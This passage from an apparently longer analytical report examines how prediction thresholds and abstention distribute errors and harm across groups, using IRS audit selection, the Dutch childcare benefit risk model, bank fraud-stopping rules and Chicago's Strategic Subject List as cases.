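Abstention can also make predictions worse for some groups when a model predicts a number, such as a patient's annual medical costs. Shah, Bu and colleagues (2022), in *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria*, had a model abstain when the predicted variance of its error was high. On insurance records, lowering coverage reduced the error for women, who were the majority, but increased it for men.

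A synthetic example with two inputs, X₁ and X₂, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, reproduces the effect. The true value is X₁ + X₂ plus random noise. For 90% of people, the noise variance is 0.1X₁ + 0.15X₂. For the other 10%, it is 0.1X₁ + 0.15(1 − X₂), so a low X₂ makes the majority easier to predict and the minority harder. When the model predicts for everyone, the average squared error is 0.125 in both groups. But a model that estimates the noise from everyone's data mostly learns the majority's pattern, so at the strictest threshold it accepts only cases where both inputs are near zero. In those cases, the error is almost zero for the majority and 0.15 for the minority.

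Shah and colleagues propose a requirement, monotonic selective risk, that every group's error must fall whenever coverage falls. They prove that sufficiency guarantees this, and so does a weaker condition, that the extracted features imply the same average outcome and the same variance in every group. In the example, estimating the noise from X₁ alone meets the requirement. The error at the strictest threshold is then 0.075 in both groups, which is half the minority's previous error but much more than the majority's.

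Training for sufficiency hurt the majority less on real data. In a test of predicting crime rates, it reduced the average error across coverage levels by 14% for communities where at least 20% of residents were Black. It raised the error by about 12% for the other communities, whose error was much lower to begin with.

### Abstaining well within overlapping groups

A threshold that works for women and for older patients may still fail older women. Casacuberta and Kanade (2025), in *Selective Omniprediction and Fair Abstention*, show how to build one classifier for many overlapping groups. In each group, it abstains at most slightly more often than the best classifier for that group from a chosen family of classifiers that are never wrong when they answer.

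The method starts with a predictor that is calibrated overall and whose average prediction is close to the true average within many combinations of groups and simple rules. This is weaker than multicalibration, which requires calibration within every group. The classifier answers when the predicted probability is very close to 0 or 1 and abstains otherwise.

Building such a predictor requires an algorithm that can learn patterns across all those combinations. The researchers tested their method only on synthetic data, and their limit on mistakes applies to the whole population, not to each group. If the classifier may be wrong in 1% of all cases and a group makes up 2% of the population, it could misclassify half of that group and stay within the limit. Controlling how often a system abstains on each group therefore doesn't prevent its mistakes from concentrating in one group.

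### Two tracks of decision

Abstention also affects the people whose cases the system refers to a human. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, argue that withholding uncertain predictions from a human decision-maker creates a "two-track decision process", in which a model aids some decisions and not others. If a lender has less data about a minority group, the model will tend to be less certain about its members. They will then go to manual review more often, wait longer and depend more on which loan officer they get, even if they are as creditworthy as other applicants.

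Under the United Kingdom's Equality Act 2010, a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Sargeant and colleagues think abstention would be hard to defend under this test because less discriminatory options exist. They prefer "selective friction", which shows the decision-maker every prediction and flags the uncertain ones.

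They acknowledge that flags could make decisions worse, since a loan officer might treat a flag as a reason to overrule a favorable prediction. They cite research in which most people's overrides either were no better than random or favored already advantaged groups. That evidence also weakens the case for abstention, which depends on people deciding better without the model when it is uncertain.

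Their argument is legal and uses hypothetical models, so it doesn't establish how often any lender's system abstains on each group. In their other example, criminal sentencing, being judged without a model is less clearly a disadvantage, because that is the normal procedure. Rabanser and Papernot point out that an institution could deliberately use uncertainty as a pretext for abstaining on people it would rather not serve.

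Setting a separate, stricter threshold for a group the model is often wrong about would protect its members from mistaken actions, but it would also send more of them to the unaided track. Whether they would be better off depends on how much a mistake and an abstention would each harm them, and Jones and colleagues left the harm from abstention to future research.

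## Tax audits in the United States and childcare benefit checks in the Netherlands

An unnecessary tax audit can hold up money that a family needs for rent. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, audited about 0.5% of the individual returns filed for 2014 and chose them partly with models. Auditing the returns that a model scores highest is a form of selective prediction in which the agency's capacity sets the threshold. If the IRS has staff for 780,000 audits, the threshold is the score of the return ranked 780,000th. An audit of someone who reported correctly is a mistaken action, called a "no-change" audit.

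### Whether a return is wrong, or by how much

A model can predict the probability that a return understates the tax owed (classification) or the amount of the understatement (regression). Suppose one return has a 90% chance of understating the tax by $500, and another has a 30% chance of understating it by $20,000. A classifier ranks the $500 return higher because that return is more likely to understate the tax. A regression model ranks the $20,000 return higher because its expected understatement is $6,000, compared with $450 for the other return.

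The classifier ranks returns by p in the formula p × b − (1 − p) × c, and regression ranks them by p × b. Neither accounts for c, the burden of an audit on someone who reported correctly.

Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, compared the two approaches on IRS data. They trained their models on about 71,900 audits from 2010 to 2014 in which the agency examined randomly chosen returns almost line by line. Random audits avoid the selective labels problem, but they are known to miss some evasion by people with high incomes.

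In the random audits, the share of returns understating tax by more than $200 rose with income, and the average understatement was largest in the top tenth by income. Yet in 2014 the IRS audited the lowest earners at a higher rate than any other group except people earning nearly $1 million.

Black and colleagues then had each model rank a held-out quarter of the returns, and simulated auditing the top 0.644%, the average audit rate for the period and equivalent to about 1.1 million audits a year. They used linear discriminant analysis, a simple classifier, to represent the IRS's traditional method. Random forests and gradient boosting are more flexible methods that combine many decision trees.

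| Model | No-change audits | Underpaid tax found | Average per audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis | 12.8% | $6.07 billion | $5,400 |
| Random forest, classification | 3.5% | $3.05 billion | $2,700 |
| Gradient boosting, classification | 4.2% | $4.05 billion | $3,600 |
| Random forest, regression | 23.3% | $10.22 billion | $9,100 |
| Gradient boosting, regression | 20.0% | $10.20 billion | $9,100 |
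| Perfect knowledge of the amounts | 0% | $29.40 billion | $26,100 |

The random forest classifier made about a quarter as many mistakes as the simple classifier but found only half as much money. The simple classifier's audit rate rose roughly with income, while the random forest concentrated on the lower middle and middle of the income range and selected nobody in the top fifth. Black and colleagues suggest that misreporting is harder to predict at high incomes, so a model that selects only near-certain errors mostly selects people with lower incomes. These audits usually find misreporting, but each one recovers relatively little.

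Switching to regression moved audits back towards high earners and more than tripled the money found with the random forest. It also raised the number of no-change audits from about 39,000 a year to about 262,000. With the same total number of audits, regression does less harm per audit only if a no-change audit is, on average, at least 6.7 times as harmful to the people the classifier selects as to the people regression selects. That is possible if the classifier's audits delay poor families' refunds, but the study can't show whether it is true because the only audit costs it measured were the IRS's.

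The researchers also tested the random forest classifier with fairness constraints. Training it towards equal audit rates in every tenth of the income range reduced the money found to $2.75 billion. Training it to give misreporters the same chance of an audit at every income reduced it to $0.69 billion. Requiring only that audit rates never fall as income rises caused a much smaller reduction, to $3.00 billion, but that was still less than a third of the amount found using regression.

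### Cheap audits for the agency, costly ones for households

Regression's advantage depends on the IRS carrying out a fixed number of audits. When Black and colleagues instead gave each model a $125 million budget, the audits selected by the random forest found $2.2 billion with regression and $3.7 billion with classification. Audits in the top tenth of incomes cost the agency up to 41 times as much as the cheapest ones, so the regression model's budget ran out sooner.

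The researchers then ranked returns by predicted gain per dollar of audit cost. Every model chose lower-income people almost exclusively, and simulated revenue rose to between $18.8 billion and $21.1 billion. Those totals are probably too high, because they combine the errors found by line-by-line examinations with the cost of ordinary audits, which check much less. The result still helps explain why an agency with a shrinking budget might focus on poorer taxpayers even if its models predict amounts well.

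The IRS does its cheapest audits by mail. It sends a letter asking for proof of one or a few items, such as evidence that a child lived with the taxpayer for more than half the year. If the agency receives no reply by the deadline, it generally disallows the item and sends a bill or keeps the refund, so an examiner may spend very little time on the case.

The same audit can be hard for the household, which has to understand the letter, find the documents and perhaps pay for advice. If the audit began before the IRS paid the refund, the IRS holds the money until the case closes, even if the return was correct. Black and colleagues cite the National Taxpayer Advocate, an official watchdog within the IRS, on families who rely on refunds for rent, car repairs and health care.

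Many of these families claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to workers with low and middle incomes. In 2014 it averaged $2,122 and could reach $6,143 for a family with three or more children. The average credit is more than five weeks' income for a household living on $20,000 a year. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports that in 2014 the IRS conducted 94% of its audits of EITC claimants by mail, and that about two-thirds of the audits began before the refund went out.

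Mail audits can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Black and colleagues cite research in which up to 75% of EITC mail audits ended in a finding against the taxpayer because of a missing or inadequate reply or an undeliverable letter. An eligible mother who never received the letter would count as a correct prediction, and this wrong outcome in the records is worse than a missing one. If the agency trained its next model on those records, the model could learn to flag people who don't answer letters.

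### Why the IRS audited Black taxpayers more often

Elzayn and colleagues studied about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and the 780,000 ordinary audits that followed, together with nearly 72,000 random audits from 2010 to 2014. The IRS doesn't record race, so they estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black from first name, surname and neighborhood. They calculated the racial gap in audit rates in two ways, one likely to understate it and the other likely to overstate it. They also compared their estimates with North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race, and the comparison supported treating the two results as lower and upper bounds.

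By these estimates, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, and results for other years between 2010 and 2018 were similar. Black taxpayers claim the EITC more often, and the IRS audits EITC claimants more often. In the researchers' preferred breakdown, this explained only about a fifth of the gap, while about 70% came from the IRS auditing Black claimants at a higher rate than other claimants. The lower-bound estimate is that it audited 3.00% of Black claimants and 1.04% of other claimants.

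Elzayn and colleagues found that Black claimants were audited at a higher rate than other claimants who had underpaid by similar amounts. This was true at every level of underpayment, so larger underpayments by Black claimants did not explain the difference. The agency's computers select most of these returns without using race, so the researchers simulated several selection rules on the random audits, each choosing 1.45% of claimants, to see which features of the process could produce the gap.

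| Selection rule | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Audits of returns with underpaid tax | Average underpayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS audits, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% | – | – |
| Largest underpayments, known perfectly | 0.74% | 1.63% | 100% | $22,578 |
| Largest underpayments, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% | 90.2% | $10,164 |
| Largest credit overclaims, known perfectly | 2.31% | 1.23% | 100% | $9,595 |
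| Largest credit overclaims, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% | 89.1% | $5,952 |

Both predictive rules are about 90% accurate at finding returns with underpaid tax, so an agency that compared them by error rate alone would see almost no difference. But the rule that predicts total underpayment finds $4,212 more per audit and reverses the racial gap.

The audit selection rules pick out different mistakes. Overclaimed credits often involve a child who doesn't qualify, and the researchers estimate that 26.6% of Black claimants' returns contained an error about a dependent, compared with 16.3% of other claimants'. They suggest that family structure contributes to this gap, because an unmarried person can't claim a partner's child even if they help to support that child. The maximum credit limits the size of an overclaim, but hidden business income has no such limit, and the claimants who hid the most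 were disproportionately not Black.

If the IRS knew exactly who had overclaimed the most and audited them, the gap would still be 1.08 points because of the choice to pursue credits and differences in who overclaims them. Using the model's predictions instead raises the gap to 1.75 points, so the model's errors add about 0.67. The remaining 0.21 points of the actual gap presumably come from differences between the simulated model and the agency's confidential process.

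These figures are not exact shares of the cause, because the effect of pursuing credits depends on what audits would target instead. With perfect knowledge, switching the target from total underpayment to overclaimed credits would move the gap by almost two points, from −0.89 to 1.08. The upper-bound method gives larger gaps in the same order: 1.61 points when audits target perfectly known overclaims, 2.61 when they target predicted overclaims, and 2.90 for actual audits.

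Missing information probably explains some of the prediction errors. The IRS uses birth records to check whether a taxpayer is related to a child. The father's Social Security number was missing from those records for 53.6% of Black claimants' returns and 36.9% of others', while mothers' numbers were missing at about the same rate for both groups. A Black father's valid claim may therefore be harder to verify. The racial gap in audit rates was especially large, at more than four percentage points, among unmarried men who claimed dependents.

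Elzayn and colleagues also tested the agency's own score for claims involving ineligible children. It wrongly flagged about 5% of Black claimants with eligible children and about 3% of other claimants with eligible children. But the rounded figures imply that about 64% of the flags on Black claimants were correct, compared with about 50% of those on other claimants. The test therefore doesn't support the idea that confident predictions were wrong more often for the group with the higher audit rate. The score wrongly flagged Black claimants at a higher rate because it flagged a larger share of them overall.

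Some of the racial gap might be avoidable even if the IRS kept pursuing credits. When the researchers removed six inputs whose distributions differed markedly by race, their model found similar amounts at the actual audit rate with a much smaller gap. The choice between classification and regression did not explain the gap. For credit overclaims, classification produced a smaller gap than regression, so the shift towards poorer taxpayers that Black and colleagues found doesn't carry over directly to race.

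If the IRS chose audits to find the most underpaid tax in total, returns with substantial business income would rise from 3% of EITC audits to 93%. Each costs about $370 to audit, compared with $23 for other EITC returns, so total examination costs would increase almost tenfold if the number of audits stayed the same. The extra underpaid tax found would exceed that cost, according to Elzayn and colleagues, but with its existing staff the IRS would probably have to audit fewer claimants.

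In 2023 the IRS announced plans to study whether it could handle more of these business cases by mail, for instance by asking for proof of deductions. Using mail could make the broader objective affordable, but it could also extend the problem of unanswered letters to self-employed people. The agency would need to check whether a missing reply meant that the claim was false.

### How the Dutch model ranked claims

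The Netherlands pays benefits towards childcare and rent. From April 2013 to November 2019, the benefits office of the Dutch tax authority ran a risk model every month to choose new or changed claims for staff to check. According to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter from the finance ministry to parliament, staff chose possible inputs from experience, and the model set their weights using examples of correct and incorrect claims. The weights changed as new examples arrived, and the inputs affected one another, so the ministry said it could not isolate the effect of any single input on a score.

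For childcare benefit, the model's inputs included income, nationality, whether the claimant had a partner, the hours of care claimed and the distance from home to the childcare center. For rent benefit, they also included whether the rent was divisible by ten, since a round number might mean the claimant hadn't copied it from the contract. The tax authority acknowledged that low incomes had raised the risk score since at least March 2016, according to NL Times' *People with low incomes under extra scrutiny at Tax Service*.

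In November 2019, officials examined the 1,000 highest childcare benefit scores from one month of that year. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, published in 2022, compares the households with those scores to all the others.

| Characteristic | 1,000 highest scores | All other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Household income under €20,000 | 82.3% | 7.3% |
| Single | 86.9% | 14.0% |
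| Dutch nationality | 78.8% | 95.5% |
| At least 200 hours of daycare | 34.7% | 1.2% |
| Living in one of the four largest cities | 30.8% | 12.5% |

Only about 7% of claimants had household incomes under €20,000, but they accounted for 82.3% of the 1,000 highest scores. A household below that income was therefore nearly 60 times as likely as a better-off one to be among those scores. The city figures show that a group can be overrepresented even when the model doesn't use the trait that defines it, since this model didn't use a claimant's place of residence.

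A high score did not always lead to a check. Staff skipped claims that were unchanged, recently checked or already under dispute, and they had time for only some of the rest. But the people they checked had similar characteristics. From 2015 to 2019, childcare claimants selected for a check reported an average personal income of €14,948, compared with €38,485 for all claimants. Only 23% of those selected had a partner, compared with 86% overall.

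The ministry also points out that people with low incomes receive the largest benefits and so risk the largest repayments. The features that raised a score therefore raised the amount someone could wrongly be told to repay. But the published figures don't give error rates by income, so the Dutch case can't show whether a stricter threshold would have raised or lowered harm per action.

### What happened after a high score

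An official asked the claimant for documents and decided whether the claim met the legal conditions, so the model never decided a claim by itself. If someone had reported a change to an existing claim, the office kept paying the old amount during the check. It paid nothing on a new claim until the check was finished, so a delay could harm a new claimant whose application was correct.

Officials reduced or stopped 60% to 70% of the claims the model selected, according to *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), a government study of what happened to those claimants. That percentage may partly reflect reasonably accurate scores, but it also depends on what officials counted as an error, and their rules were extremely strict.

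Until October 2019, an official could reject an entire childcare claim because a document was missing or the parent hadn't paid a small part of their own contribution. The office could then stop the benefit and demand all of it back. It also trained the model on the results of checks on people on a watchlist. A claim with a minor fault could therefore be labelled incorrect in the training data, and the model could learn to flag similar claims. After reviewing the model, the Ministerie van Financiën suggested using random samples and control groups. With proportionate rules for judging errors, such checks could have shown whether low-income claimants really made more serious mistakes.

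### Harm from the scores and harm from the repayment rules

A hypothetical example can separate the effect of the scores from that of the repayment rules. Suppose poorer families receive €12,000 a year in childcare benefit and better-off families receive €4,000. In every claim they check, officials find a fault affecting 5% of the benefit. If they choose claims at random, 7% come from poorer families, compared with 82% if they choose by score.

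| Average repayment | Claims chosen at random | Claims chosen by score |
|---|---|---|
| Repay only the faulty 5% | €228 | €528 |
| Repay the whole benefit | €4,560 | €10,560 |

Choosing by score multiplies the average repayment by 2.3, and the all-or-nothing rule multiplies it by 20, for a combined factor of 46. The comparison gives each euro equal weight for both kinds of family, which understates the harm to poorer families.

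The actual history also suggests that the repayment rules caused much of the harm. Between 2004 and 2019, the tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay thousands of euros, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives*. That period began nine years before the model came into use. Parents lost their homes, marriages broke up, and social workers removed more than 1,600 children from affected families. A parliamentary inquiry blamed the government, parliament and the courts, including the country's highest administrative court, which had kept approving the all-or-nothing approach after its consequences became known. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

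Parents who owed a large repayment could face further penalties. According to the Ministerie van Financiën, once a debt exceeded a certain amount, officials sometimes attributed it too readily to intent or gross negligence. They then refused the parent a payment plan based on what the family could afford, which could leave the family below the subsistence minimum. The tax authority also sometimes refused to cooperate with a voluntary debt settlement. Selection by the model exposed more low-income families to a check that could end in a large debt, though it did not automatically lead to a label of intent or gross negligence.

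Officials also used the scores outside the monthly checks. According to the 2021 letter to parliament, investigations of suspected organized benefit fraud had not used the model. But the ministry found the following year that the scores had gone to a screening team that helped start such investigations. Officials also used the scores when choosing addresses for joint inspections with other agencies. A 2023 review by the accounting firm PwC concluded that sharing scores with these inspection partnerships had not directly led to benefit cuts. The parliamentary inquiry nevertheless found that the model had contributed to unequal treatment and stigma.

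To find out whether officials treated people selected by the model more harshly, the 2024 study compared 1,200 of their files with 1,200 from other types of check. The closest comparison was with childcare claims selected because the benefit was large. Officials carried out repeated checks for the same year in 53 of 600 childcare cases selected by the model and 67 of 600 in the comparison group. When claimants sent no reply or an incomplete one, officials sent a reminder in 71 of 221 model cases and 14 of 197 comparison cases. The comparison group for rent benefit was unsuitable because officials had often checked those people shortly before and didn't check them again.

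The researchers found no sign that checks were harsher when the model had selected the claimant. The main difference was that officials more often marked those claimants for special handling in future, though this seldom led to another check. Since both groups went through the same strict system, the result doesn't show how much better off the claimants would have been if nobody had selected them. The researchers also didn't assess whether the model's selections were justified.

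The model selected more than 80,000 people, and the agency that compensates victims of the childcare benefit scandal has recognized about 5,500 of them, or about 7%, as victims. The share among childcare claimants was probably higher, because the 80,000 include people selected only for rent benefit. These shares don't measure the harm done by the scores, because some of the 5,500 may have become victims through other checks.

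## Payment fraud: thresholds that change with the amount

The models used to select people for tax audits and benefit checks did not account for the cost of checking someone who had done nothing wrong. A bank deciding whether to stop a payment can calculate the costs for each decision separately, because it knows the amount at stake. Researchers have used this calculation to set the threshold for stopping a payment, so that the threshold falls as the amount rises. They mostly count the bank's own costs, and either leave out the customer's cost or assume a value for it.

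### The cost table

*Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (Höppner, Baesens and colleagues, 2020) starts from a table of what each decision costs the bank. In the table, A is the payment amount and h is the cost of investigating the payment and contacting the customer.

| | Legitimate payment | Fraudulent payment |
|---|---|---|
| Let it through | 0 | A |
| Stop and check it | h | h |

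If the probability of fraud is p, letting the payment through costs p × A on average, and stopping it costs h. The bank should therefore stop it when

p > h/A.

The general rule c/(b + c) gives the same threshold, since a wrong stop costs h and a right one saves A − h.

In one example, a €1,000 transfer has a 10% chance of being fraudulent and a check costs €10. Letting the transfer through costs €100 on average. The threshold for checking a transfer of this size is a 1% chance of fraud, so the bank stops the payment even though it is 90% likely to be legitimate.

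With the same €10 check, the threshold is 10% for a €100 payment and 0.1% for a €10,000 payment, and payments of €10 or less always go through. About a third of the frauds in the researchers' card data were for less than €1.10. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Cost-sensitive learning* points out that a missed fraud can lead to further fraudulent use of the card, so stopping one of these small frauds could save more than its amount.

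Höppner and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a set of boosted decision trees to minimize these costs directly, and compared them with standard versions. On a public dataset of 284,807 card payments, 492 of them fraudulent, the new training reduced total costs by an average of €2,005.83 for logistic regression and €169.44 for the trees. Each test covered half the payments, so the savings were about 1.4 cents and 0.1 cents per payment. On 31,763 payments from a large bank, the savings were €0.62 and €3.25 per payment.

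A saving of €0.62 per payment would come to €62,000 a day for a bank handling 100,000 payments a day. But 1.6% of the payments in the bank's data were fraudulent, compared with 0.17% in the card data, so the savings on ordinary traffic could be much smaller. The results also don't show how much the changing threshold itself saves, because the standard models used it too. On the bank's data, the cost-trained logistic regression saved the most money but had the worst F1 score, which combines the share of stopped payments that were fraudulent with the share of frauds caught.

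### Adding the customer's cost

In the cost table, a wrongly stopped payment costs €10 whether the customer was buying shoes or paying the rent. Höppner and colleagues mention that a bank could instead use a figure reflecting the customer's inconvenience, but their experiments don't include one.

If a wrong stop also costs the customer k, stopping a payment costs h + (1 − p) × k on average, and the threshold becomes

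p > (h + k)/(A + k).

Suppose stopping the €1,000 transfer, which has a 10% chance of being fraud, would cost a legitimate customer €50. The average cost of stopping it then rises from €10 to €55. That is still less than the €100 average loss from letting it through, so the bank should stop the payment. If the customer's cost is €500, perhaps because the money was for an emergency, the average cost of stopping the payment rises to €460, and the bank should let it through. The decision changes when the customer's cost reaches €100.

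| Amount | Threshold with no customer cost | With €50 | With €500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100 | 10% | 40% | 85% |
| €1,000 | 1% | 5.7% | 34% |
| €10,000 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 4.9% |

If the rule doesn't include a cost to the customer, it allows a much higher share of mistaken stops on large payments than on small ones. Suppose a €1,200 rent payment and a €150 purchase each have a 5% chance of being fraudulent. The thresholds for stopping them are 0.8% and 6.7%, so the bank stops the rent payment and lets the purchase through, and 95% of such rent stops are mistaken. If a wrong stop also does more harm when the payment is for rent, the covariance between mistakes and harm is positive. Including a customer cost that grows with the amount would limit this effect. For example, if a wrong stop costs the customer half the amount, the threshold never falls below a third.

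Elkan had included a customer cost in a 2001 example. Refusing a legitimate payment costs $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one gains $20 because it may prevent further fraud. Approving a legitimate payment earns 2% of its amount. With these figures, a $1,000 payment should be refused if its probability of fraud is above 3.8%. However, the example assumes that annoying a customer costs $20 whoever the customer is.

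### FraudFox and the curved boundary

*FraudFox* (Butler, Fan and Faloutsos, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to decide which orders to investigate. Butler and colleagues say it is wrong to simply multiply an order's price by its probability of fraud and investigate when the result is high, because investigators would check almost every expensive order and could delay honest customers. The threshold h/A is a rule of this kind, since p > h/A means the same as p × A > h.

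Their own rule adds the profit on an honest order and a cost for annoying an honest customer. Let v be the price, m the profit margin, d the share of the price lost to fraud, and f the cost of the annoyance, such as a coupon or lost future business. Accepting an order gains v × m if it is honest and loses v × d if it is fraudulent. Investigating it costs h, plus f if the customer is honest. Accepting is more profitable when

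p < (h + f + v × m)/(v × (m + d) + f).

This boundary is a hyperbola when plotted against price. With a 10% margin, a 90% loss, a $10 investigation and a $50 annoyance cost, it falls from 47% for a $100 order to 15% for a $1,000 order and 10.5% for a $10,000 order. It then levels off towards 10%, whereas h/A keeps falling towards zero. A $1,000 order with a 10% chance of fraud would therefore go through, even if f were zero.

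The profit margin accounts for much of this difference. The formula counts no profit from honest orders that Amazon investigates, as if every investigation lost the sale. If honest orders went ahead after the check, the boundary for a $1,000 order would be (h + f)/(v × d + f), or 6.3%, and Amazon would investigate the order. That boundary is close to the 5.7% from Höppner and colleagues' table with a €50 customer cost.

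Butler and colleagues show that fraud losses fell after Amazon introduced the system, but they don't report how many honest customers it delayed. They simplified the production system by replacing the curve with straight segments, which they fitted to the number of investigations and the value of the fraud caught. Neither objective measures the effect on honest customers. The annoyance cost f is a cost to Amazon, so it might not include the harm to a customer who missed a deadline because of a delay but kept shopping there.

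### Assumed costs

Published estimates differ on whether a missed fraud or a false alarm costs more. *SecureBank* (2025) assumes, for its experiments, that a missed fraud costs 50 times as much as a false alarm, which implies a threshold of about 2%. *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (2026) assumes that wrongly declining a payment costs more than a single fraud, because the customer may take future business elsewhere. That implies a threshold above 50%. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021) lists the design of such cost estimates as an open problem when some of the harm is hard to express in money.

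*PixSim* (2026), a simulation of instant payments, estimates the harm from wrongly refused transfers in Brazilian reais. In one 20-day test, an automatic score rule refused 43 legitimate transfers and human analysts refused 361. The harm was 3,200 reais for the automatic refusals and 28,700 for the analysts', or about 74 and 80 reais per mistake. The automatic rule's mistakes were therefore no more harmful on average than the analysts', but the estimates are imprecise and the harm is simulated.

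### Who bears wrong declines and frozen accounts

In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, found that Wells Fargo had frozen more than a million accounts because a faulty automated filter suspected fraudulent deposits. Customers couldn't access any of their money at the bank for at least two weeks on average. The CFPB concluded that the bank could have responded without harming them.

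According to *CFPB Orders Wells Fargo to Pay $3.7 Billion*, each customer with a frozen account was due at least $150 in compensation. Setting the customer cost at €150 in the earlier example would be enough to let the €1,000 payment through. However, the $150 was a minimum payment for a frozen account and doesn't measure what a stopped payment costs.

A freeze can also do harm that far exceeds the suspected amount. Freezing a whole account over one $200 deposit can prevent at most a $200 loss on that deposit, but it may leave an honest customer unable to pay for rent or food. India's central bank has proposed freezing only the disputed money, according to Free Press Journal's *Bank Account Flagged Over Cyber Fraud, Will All Your Money Be Frozen?* (2026). That would reduce the harm from a mistaken freeze.

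Bank of America issued prepaid cards for unemployment benefits in 12 states, and from fall 2020 to mid-2021 it relied solely on an automated filter to handle cardholders' reports of errors, according to the CFPB's *Bank of America, N.A.* There was a lot of real fraud at the time, but the regulator found that the filter "set a low bar" for freezing benefits and harmed thousands of legitimate cardholders, as Compliance Chief 360's *BofA Faces $425 Million in Penalties from Two Enforcement Actions* reports. A stricter threshold for freezing accounts would probably have helped. In 2023, the CFPB also alleged that a Minneapolis-based bank had frozen the accounts of tens of thousands of benefit recipients, which the bank neither admitted nor denied, according to JD Supra's *CFPB Orders National Bank to Pay Nearly $21 Million For Alleged Misconduct*.

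Business customers complain of freezes too. Place (2026), in *Frozen or stolen?*, reports on a precious-metals dealer who is suing Bank of America over about $50,000 that he says has been frozen for 18 months. None of these reports compares wrong freezes by income, payment size or fraud score, so they show that mistakes can be very harmful, but not whether the most harmful ones become more common as the score rises.

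Under UK regulations that HM Treasury (2024) introduced, a bank that delays a payment because it suspects fraud must cover any charges and interest the customer incurs as a result, even if the payment never goes through. This gives banks a reason to include those costs when they set their thresholds. The regulations may not cover other losses, and the law firm Browne Jacobson describes concerns that delays could disrupt house purchases.

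Evidence is better for the benefits of fighting scams than for the harm these delays cause. Frontier Economics' *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection* reports that scam losses fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year, after the UK required payment companies to reimburse victims. The evaluation did not cover the rules on delaying payments, so it can't show whether those delays prevent more harm than they cause.

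### When AI agents make the payments

Srivastava and Paul (2026), in *Agentic Commerce Bench*, tested fraud checks on simulated purchases by AI agents that spend money without a person approving each payment. They don't report errors by amount, but they assume that a human review costs $1, which is 143 times the median payment of $0.007 in the real data behind the simulation. For a payment of that size, the threshold h/A is above 1, so no probability of fraud could justify a review.

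The checks flagged 6.5% of legitimate sessions and blocked 0.9%. At the median payment of $0.007, running the checks cost 7.2 times the value of the payments they protected. The cost would roughly equal that value at a median of $0.05 and fall to 30% of it at $0.50. These figures use the same error rates at every amount, so they don't show whether the checks are equally reliable for small and large payments. Srivastava and Paul suggest that people should review an agent once enough evidence has built up against it, instead of reviewing individual payments.

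### Why scores must be calibrated at each amount

A bank with a single threshold mainly needs its scores to be accurate near that threshold. When the threshold depends on the amount, the scores must be accurate near 10% for €100 payments and near 0.1% for €10,000 payments, and good calibration on average doesn't guarantee either.

Suppose 2,000 payments all score 2%, half of them for €100 and half for €5,000. Forty are fraudulent, which matches the score, but 39 of those are for €100. If a check costs €10, the threshold is 10% for the small payments and 0.2% for the large ones, so the bank stops all the large payments and none of the small ones. It expects to prevent 20 frauds worth €100,000 at a cost of €10,000, but it prevents only one, worth €5,000. It loses €5,000 overall and stops 999 legitimate payments. A €50 cost to the customer for each of those stops would add €49,950 to the loss.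 If the harm also depends on what a payment is for, the scores need to be accurate for each purpose, such as rent or travel.

Höppner and colleagues assume calibrated scores, but their training method can push scores away from the true probabilities. For €1,000 payments with a true 10% chance of fraud, the method minimizes an average cost of 100 × (1 − s) + 10 × s, where s is the model's score. This cost is lowest when s is 100%. That score leads to the right decision under the original cost table, but it would also lead the bank to wrongly stop the payment when the customer's cost is €500.

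Scores also become less accurate as fraud changes. Butler and colleagues observe that criminals test a system and then stay just below its threshold, so the scores there may understate the true probability of fraud. In *PixSim*, wrong refusals rose by 5–14% when the types of fraud changed after training.

Calibration is hardest to check for large payments because their thresholds are so low. If 0.1% of €10,000 payments with a certain score are fraudulent, a bank needs the outcomes of 10,000 such payments to see about ten frauds. Tax and colleagues describe getting unbiased outcomes by always approving a share of transactions, which deliberately lets some fraud through. In this example, the ten frauds would cost €100,000.

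## Policing: Chicago's list of high-risk people and British face searches

Police forces have no figure for the harm of an unnecessary home visit or a wrongful arrest that compares to a bank's estimate of its losses from a missed fraud. The Chicago police used a model to rank people by their risk of involvement in gun violence, but then did little that could have protected the people ranked highest. British police use face-matching software to search a database of custody photographs. In 2024, police chiefs raised the software's match threshold to reduce errors that fell mostly on women, young people and ethnic minorities, but they reversed the change when forces complained of lost leads.

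### How Chicago scored people

Starting in 2012, researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built six versions of Chicago's risk model. The first was meant to predict only who would die in a homicide, while later versions predicted who would be the victim or the offender in a shooting. The first version produced the pilot Strategic Subject List, which named 426 people in March 2013. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) evaluated the pilot for the research organization RAND in *Predictions put into practice*.

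The first version counted homicide victims whom police had once arrested with the person or with one of the person's co-arrestees. Recent links counted for more, and the estimated risk rose ever more steeply with the number of links. For some people it reached thousands of times the general public's risk. Saunders and colleagues attribute such figures more to the shape of the fitted curve than to real danger. The developers capped the score at "500+".

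The department planned to list the 20 highest scorers in each police district and everyone at the cap. Officials then changed the list using their own intelligence, so the final list included many, but not all, of the highest scorers.

Even people with very high scores were unlikely to die in a homicide. The 426 people on the list had an average score of 269, and three of them (0.7%, or one in 142) died in homicides over the following year. That was about 233 times the rate among residents with no criminal record.

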